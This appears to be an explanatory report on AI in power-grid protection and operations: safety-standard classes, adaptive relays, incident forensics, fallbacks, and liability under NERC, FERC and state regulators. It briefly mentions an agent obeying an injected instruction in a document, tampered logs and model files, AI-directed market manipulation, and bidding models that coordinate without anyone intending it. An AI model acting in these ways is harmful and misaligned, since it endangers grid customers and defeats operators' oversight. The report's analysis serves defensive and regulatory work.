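| Usage level | Role of the AI | Grid example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Inside the safety system, with automatic decisions possible | Neural network that trips a breaker |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without automatic decisions | Model that diagnoses a relay's condition |
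| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | Model that helps to calculate relay settings |
| C | Outside the safety function but with an indirect effect on it | Voltage controller that changes how often a relay has to act |
| D | Outside, with no effect because of separation | Load forecast on an isolated server |

It also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra verification, and class III had no known adequate methods when the report came out. Deep-learning models are more likely to be in class II or III. Level D is the only level with a recognized route for class III models, and the only one where a model of any class may keep learning while in operation.

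The voltage controller could be at level C even though it trips nothing, and if its model is in class III, there is no accepted way to show that it is safe enough. Strictly separating it from the protection system moves it to level D and removes the problem. A large language model that decided when to trip a line would most likely be a class III technology at level A1, so the report and CISA's guidance lead to the same conclusion. They differ on smaller models with a narrow task, which could be used in a safety function if engineers can meet the class II conditions.

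The successor documents keep this approach. BSI, the British standards body, describes ISO/IEC TS 22440 as joint work by the international committees for AI and functional safety. The part of TS 22440 that contains examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record. The draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* covers class I software, and class II only together with TS 22440. It does not include class III software, although the standard can still apply to the hardware that runs it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists this third edition as expected in early 2027. Until then the 2010 edition applies, so a supplier that advertises a certified AI safety function today should be able to explain what the certificate covers.

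### The case for adaptive protection

Some engineers reasonably want protection to become more flexible. A relay with a fixed threshold relies on a short circuit drawing far more current than normal load. Spinning generators supply that current, but solar and battery inverters typically limit their output to little more than their rated current.

Adaptive protection changes a relay's trip threshold when the network changes. For example, a line might carry up to 600 amperes of load and have a relay that trips at 900. With the main grid connected, a short circuit draws 4,000 amperes and the relay trips. If a storm separates the area from the grid and the area runs on inverters that can supply only 720 amperes, the relay doesn't trip and the fault continues. The line's load stays below 400 amperes when the area runs alone, so a threshold of 550 would detect the fault without tripping on normal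 load.

This example needs no AI, because a conventional rule can select the lower threshold when the breaker to the main grid opens. Machine learning becomes more attractive when there are too many network states for such rules, or when a fault draws less current than normal load, as can happen when a broken conductor lies on dry ground. However, a wrong setting stays hidden until a fault occurs, possibly months later, when there is only a tenth of a second to correct it.

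A reasonable compromise is to let a model help calculate settings offline, have engineers verify them, and store a few approved groups in the relay. Conventional logic then chooses among them and returns to a default group if it loses contact. If a learned model makes the choice, the model is probably at level A1 again, and a second relay with fixed settings should back it up. However, those fixed settings may miss the weak faults that led the utility to make the first relay adaptive.

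### After an incident

Staff should stabilize the grid before investigating the AI. Once the fallback is in control, they should save the evidence before anyone restarts, updates or resets anything. Some logs were lost that way after the attack on the Polish heating plant. The evidence includes measurements, prompts, documents the agent read, commands, gate decisions and the exact model file. CISA recommends logging the AI under a different identity from ordinary users and machines.

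If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the utility has to ask the supplier immediately to preserve the version that was in use, because otherwise nobody can reproduce what happened. If it is a language model, investigators should also run it on the saved inputs many times, since its answers can vary.

| Finding | Likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| The saved model repeats the error, and its inputs match independent instruments | Fault in the model |
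| The inputs disagree with independent instruments | Broken sensor or falsified data |
| The agent followed an instruction in a document | Prompt injection or an outdated procedure |
| The gateway received a command that is missing from the agent's log | Stolen key, altered log or failed logging |
| The model file differs from the approved version | Unapproved update or tampering |

Several of these findings could result from either an attack or an accident. Until staff can rule out an attack, they should revoke the agent's credentials and replace any other keys stored on the same server. The fallback needs its own credentials, because otherwise revoking the agent's access could disable the fallback too.

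Reporting deadlines start while the cause is still uncertain. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes a July 2026 count by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, in which two of the 19 federal cybersecurity regulations attributed to energy require incident reports. One is the Department of Energy's Form OE-417, and the other is CIP-008-6, under which utilities report to CISA and the industry's information-sharing center. Utilities can already use the OE-417 form for both. A proposed federal rule would add a report due within 24 to 72 hours, depending on the type of incident.

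These rules are a poor source of lessons about AI. In the first four years of CIP-008-6, utilities filed 16 reports, and none met the standard's definition of a "Reportable Cyber Security Incident". If a model opens the wrong line with no attacker involved, that is probably not a cyber incident, though the resulting disturbance may be reportable if it is large enough. Ampyx Cyber's Patrick Miller also suspects the details that make a report useful may count as protected system information under CIP-011.

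Before the AI returns to service, the utility should reinstall it from a verified copy, fix the cause and add the incident to its acceptance tests. It should also keep falsified measurements out of the next training set, since the model could otherwise learn to treat the attack as normal. If nobody can find the cause, the utility can still use the AI for advice but has little basis for restoring its authority to act.

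### When an outside service disappears

A hosted model can fail without any fault at the utility, because it depends on the cloud provider, the supplier and the connection. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. A sound fallback easily covers those hours if they fall at random, but a storm can cut the connection just when the grid is hardest to run.

Existing standards offer little guidance on designing the fallback. The 2025 review *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* finds that none of the main functional-safety and security standards was written for control loops that run through the cloud. How to certify the transfer of authority from a cloud service to a local controller remains unsolved. A utility can reduce its exposure to this problem by keeping the complete fallback on site, including its settings, credentials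 and clock.

A supplier can also withdraw a model permanently. If the utility needs nine months to approve a replacement and the contract provides only three months' notice, the utility must run on the fallback for six months. The notice period should therefore be at least as long as the approval process. A locally installed model avoids sudden withdrawal, though the supplier may still stop fixing its security flaws.

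The most serious case is a shared failure at many companies. Suppose 15 aggregators in continental Europe each use the same service to discharge 250 megawatts of batteries. The grid can absorb the loss of any one of them, but if a faulty update stops all 15 at once, it loses 3,750 megawatts. That is more than the 3,000-megawatt loss that the region's fastest reserve is sized to cover. No company's own tests would reveal this, and each company's fallback could look adequate on its own.

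Suppliers can limit the damage by sending an update to a few customers first and waiting before sending it to the rest. The fallback should also be gradual, because thousands of batteries returning to the same schedule in the same second would create a new disturbance. Ramping them down over ten minutes gives slower reserves time to take over. CISA recommends an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, which would help each utility find its exposure. Grid operators would need to combine these inventories to see how much power depends on one supplier.

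### How often do utilities practice?

There seems to be no public data on how often utilities practice running without their AI. CISA advises that their safety and incident procedures include ways to bypass or replace an AI system, but it doesn't specify how often to rehearse them.

The interval matters because a standby controller can break without anyone noticing. If hidden faults occur at a rate λ and staff test the fallback at intervals of *T*, the average chance that it is broken when needed is roughly

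λ · *T* / 2

If a fallback develops one hidden fault every ten years on average, a yearly test leaves about a 5% chance that it will be broken when needed, and a monthly test about 0.4%. These figures assume that each test finds every fault, which a drill in calm weather will not do. A utility can start by testing one voltage regulator with a crew on site, then repeat the test when solar output is changing quickly, because a fallback that has taken over only on quiet nights is largely untested.

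## Who answers for a wrong action by AI?

When a wrong action by AI causes an outage, a working fallback can shorten it, but reliability regulators in North America still hold the utility responsible, even if another company made the mistake. The utility may then try to recover money from the companies that supplied and installed the AI. How much it gets depends largely on contracts signed years earlier.

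### One outage and four parties

In a hypothetical case at a US transmission utility, an AI component recommends switching actions to operators. One company supplied the model, and another, the system integrator, connected it to the utility's software. One summer afternoon, the component recommends opening a line for maintenance, and the operator approves the action 20 seconds later. The power shifts to a second line and overloads it. A relay disconnects that line, and 40,000 customers lose power for three hours. Investigators find four mistakes.

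| Party | Mistake | Who can hold it to account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility | Installed a model update without repeating the acceptance tests | NERC, FERC, the state regulator and customers |
| Operator | Approved without running a power-flow calculation | Mainly the utility, as employer |
| Integrator | Entered the second line's rating 20% too high | Mainly the utility, under their contract |
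| Model supplier | Released an update that gave worse recommendations | Mainly the utility, under their contract, and possibly customers in court |

NERC can penalize only the utility, because the other three are not registered entities. Customers have more options. A Mondaq article (2026) about power generators lists three possible claims: product liability against the AI supplier for a defective algorithm, negligence against the power company for poor oversight or testing, and strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for abnormally dangerous activities.

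In this case, negligence would be the easiest to argue, because the skipped tests are a documented lapse, while a defect in a learned model is hard to prove. Strict liability looks weakest, since running a power line is an ordinary activity with or without AI. But many US utilities' terms of service limit what customers can claim for an outage caused by ordinary negligence, so customers may bear much of the loss.

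### How NERC would set a penalty

After a blackout, NERC or a regional entity can penalize the utility only if it finds that the utility broke a specific requirement. The utility might, for example, have installed the update without the authorization that CIP-010 requires, or failed to keep its lines within their limits.

If there was a violation, enforcement staff look up a starting penalty in a table. Certrec's *NERC’s Severity-Based Sanctions Guidelines* explains that the table gives a range for each combination of the requirement's risk factor and the violation's severity. Staff normally start at the bottom of the range but may start higher.

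They then adjust the amount based on the utility's compliance history and whether it reported the violation itself, cooperated, and had a compliance program, according to Mondaq. They also consider whether managers took part in an intentional violation or tried to hide one. Cooperation can raise or lower the penalty, as *Considerations in Applying Credit in Penalty Assessments for an Entity's Cooperation* (Hattery, 2022) explains from the perspective of a regional entity's enforcement staff.

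A notice in the Federal Register raised the maximum penalty under federal law to $1,584,648 per violation per day in 2025. If one violation lasted the two weeks between the update and the outage, the maximum would be about $22 million. The actual penalty would probably be far lower, and a settlement can replace the calculated amount, according to an article on LexBlog.

The same article advises utilities to document their compliance program and show that they follow it, to report violations promptly, and to start fixing problems on their own initiative. An AI component makes this harder. If a utility's policy requires acceptance tests after every update and the utility skips one, the policy is evidence that it broke its own rules. And a utility that doesn't record model versions may not notice an unauthorized update, so it cannot report the violation before an auditor finds it.

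The evidence that self-reporting helps companies avoid penalties is encouraging but indirect. Crowell & Moring's *What 2025 Enforcement Actions Show About FERC's Priorities* reports that self-reported matters in FERC's 2025 enforcement report closed without a penalty. Most of them involved tariffs (the approved terms on which companies sell power or use the grid) rather than reliability violations that cut off customers.

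No published NERC or FERC enforcement case appears to have centered on AI. Outsiders cannot be certain, because NERC sometimes withholds the details. In one public penalty notice, for example, NERC (2018) removed confidential information and called the company an "Unidentified Registered Entity". Mondaq therefore treats it as an open question whether a violation caused by an AI decision would carry the same enforcement risk as one caused by a person. It probably would, because the standards bind the company whether a person or a program made the decision, and even unintentional violations can lead to penalties.

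### FERC's guidance on AI in trading

FERC's enforcement office addressed responsibility for AI in its 2026 Report on Enforcement, released on 19 November 2026, but only for energy trading. *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes this as the agency's first public compliance guidance on the subject.

FERC's Anti-Manipulation Rule prohibits fraud in wholesale energy markets. A violation requires scienter, meaning the company acted intentionally or recklessly. Under the guidance, a trader cannot defend against a manipulation charge by arguing that the AI chose the trades and that no person intended to deceive anyone. Relying on AI is not "a pathway around the scienter element", and investigators will look for intent in how people trained and monitored the AI.

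FERC's enforcement office recommends that companies test AI trading strategies on past market data, audit them, and remind traders that the usual rules apply. It advises them to keep the prompts and instructions they used to train the AI, since existing rules may require some sellers to retain such records for five years. It also recommends training models to avoid manipulation, possibly with data from past enforcement cases, but this could backfire because the data includes examples of how to manipulate a market.

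The guidance is not binding. FERC (2025) described the previous year's edition as a staff report that did not necessarily reflect the Commission's views. Baker Botts warns that ignoring the guidance could still count against a company in an investigation. It also notes that only federal courts can issue a final ruling in a manipulation case that doesn't settle, so a judge may disagree with FERC about AI.

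The guidance doesn't cover the hypothetical outage, which involved no trading, but its basic principle extends easily to operations. A reliability violation, unlike manipulation, doesn't require intent, so a utility that blamed its AI for an overload would have an even weaker defense than a trader who did the same. This is an inference, and FERC has not ruled on it. The guidance's detailed advice is less useful for operations, where replaying past data is a weaker test.

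A program that bids a power plant into the market may also decide when the plant runs. Mondaq warns that if the program leaves the plant unable to deliver promised power during a shortage, the owner could face financial penalties under market rules and scrutiny for manipulation. Generators that use similar models might also coordinate their bids unintentionally and face accusations of collusion.

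### What state regulators have done

State commissions regulate retail rates and local distribution, which the CIP standards mostly do not cover. Mondaq found that none had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations as of August 2026, and none appears to have issued rules by early December.

Arizona opened the first inquiry, docket AU-00000A-26-0060, on 24 March, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026). Márquez Peterson asked electric, gas and larger water companies to describe how they use AI in areas such as forecasting, storm response and procurement. The inquiry is partly meant to encourage the use of AI, since its title refers to delivering energy and water "more efficiently and reliably". Mondaq expected a workshop in October 2026, but no public account of the workshop or its results seems to exist.

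On 17 September, New York's Public Service Commission gave utilities 60 days to account for their use of AI by filing an inventory of every use, along with their policies and procedures. Utility Dive reports that the commission will compare these procedures with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. The commission's definition of AI includes systems that only make predictions, such as load forecasting tools.

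New York's process begins with the utilities' own descriptions, not an inspection of their systems, although the headline of Walton (2026), *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, calls it an audit. The first reports were due in mid-November, and the commission does not appear to have published any findings. According to WXXI News, it plans to use the reports to decide what future regulations are needed.

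In Connecticut, the attorney general and the state's consumer advocate petitioned the utility regulator in October for a similar review. Keller (2026) reports in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* that they cited statements by the utility companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI. The review would cover human oversight of each system and, according to WSHU, the use of outside vendors. The regulator does not appear to have responded.

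Utilities have answered these inquiries in general terms. National Grid told WXXI News that it would provide the inventory and that it has controls to protect customer data and comply with the law. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to improve customer service, find equipment problems early, and strengthen inspections and mapping. Neither statement addresses who would be responsible if an AI component cut off customers.

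EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), an industry article with images from the company Delta Energy & Communications, argues that regulators need to know what an AI system does, how much authority it has, how it has performed and what its audit trail contains, but not how it is built. This position would suit many suppliers.

That is reasonable for routine oversight, but after an outage the utility may also need to test the old and new versions of the model. The contract should guarantee access for such tests, which the supplier can provide without revealing the model's design.

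### Contracts, insurance and rates

Suppose the outage costs the utility $12 million. Software contracts often cap a supplier's liability at an amount tied to its fees. If the cap is $400,000 for the model supplier and $2 million for the integrator, the utility must cover the other $9.6 million even if both companies accept full blame.

A supplier can reasonably argue that a contract worth $400,000 a year cannot support unlimited liability for blackouts, especially when the utility controls the data and approves the commands. The utility can answer that a low cap on liability gives the supplier little reason to test its updates carefully. One compromise is a higher cap for failures that only the supplier could have prevented, such as an update it released without notice.

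Some common protections would not apply to this outage. Mondaq advises generators to allocate liability for data breaches in their contracts, but the invented case involves no breach. Standard liability and property insurance may exclude losses related to AI or cyber incidents, and a separate cyber policy may pay only if there was an attack. A utility should ask its insurer, in writing, whether it covers losses from a wrong command that the utility's own AI recommended.

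The state regulator then helps decide how to split the remaining cost between customers, who pay through their rates, and shareholders. Regulators generally let utilities recover costs they incurred prudently, but the skipped acceptance tests would make it hard for the utility to argue that it was prudent.

Rates also affect which safeguards a utility buys. US utilities usually earn a return on capital investment but only recover their operating expenses. If a regulator allows a 9% return, a utility earns $450,000 in the first year on a $5 million runtime gate, but earns nothing on the $450,000 a year it spends on a team to keep the gate's line ratings correct. If the utility cuts the team between rate reviews, it may keep the savings until the next one. It therefore has a financial reason to build the gate and neglect the data it depends on.

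EEPower warns that this preference for capital also pushes utilities to run systems on their own premises, even where a cloud service would be better for customers. It proposes treating AI deployment as a capital investment wherever the software runs, and retraining and monitoring as recurring maintenance. This would reduce the bias against cloud services, but utilities could still profit by cutting maintenance. A regulator could instead approve a fixed budget for testing and monitoring and require the utility to return any unspent money to customers.

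### The operator who followed or refused the advice

NERC penalizes the company, so the operator in the invented case would mainly face discipline at work. Traders are more exposed because, according to Baker Botts, FERC may hold them personally responsible for manipulation that an AI directed. No published case seems to settle how a regulator or court would treat a grid operator who followed bad advice from an AI or rejected good advice.

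If the operator had refused to open the line and the equipment had failed a week later for lack of maintenance, the log would show that a person had overruled a correct recommendation. Such cases could discourage operators from refusing recommendations, so a utility can decide beforehand to judge their decisions by the time and information they had, whatever the outcome.

EEPower proposes that every action that changes the grid's state should trace back to a human decision or a procedure that a human approved. This would help investigators, but it could also attribute other people's mistakes to the operator on shift. In the invented case, the operator could have caught the wrong line rating, but the integrator entered it and the utility accepted it. The records should name those responsible for the rating as well as the person who approved the switching.

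### What logs would prove

Good records can establish the sequence of events, but they leave some questions about responsibility open.

| Question | Useful record | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the AI recommend the action? | A signed message from the component's own identity | Whether somebody had manipulated its inputs |
| Did the update cause the mistake? | Both model files and the saved inputs | How often the old version would have made the same mistake |
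| Did the operator approve? | The login, the time and a copy of the screen | Whether the operator understood the recommendation |
| Who entered the wrong rating? | The change record for the network model | Whether the utility should have noticed |

Logs can also hurt the utility that keeps them, because the supplier and the integrator would both cite the 20-second approval as evidence of poor supervision. If the utility recorded less to avoid this, regulators would still hold it responsible, and it would have no way to show what the other companies did wrong. The utility should also keep its own copy of the records, protected against alteration. Otherwise, the supplier may control the evidence in a dispute over the supplier's own mistake.
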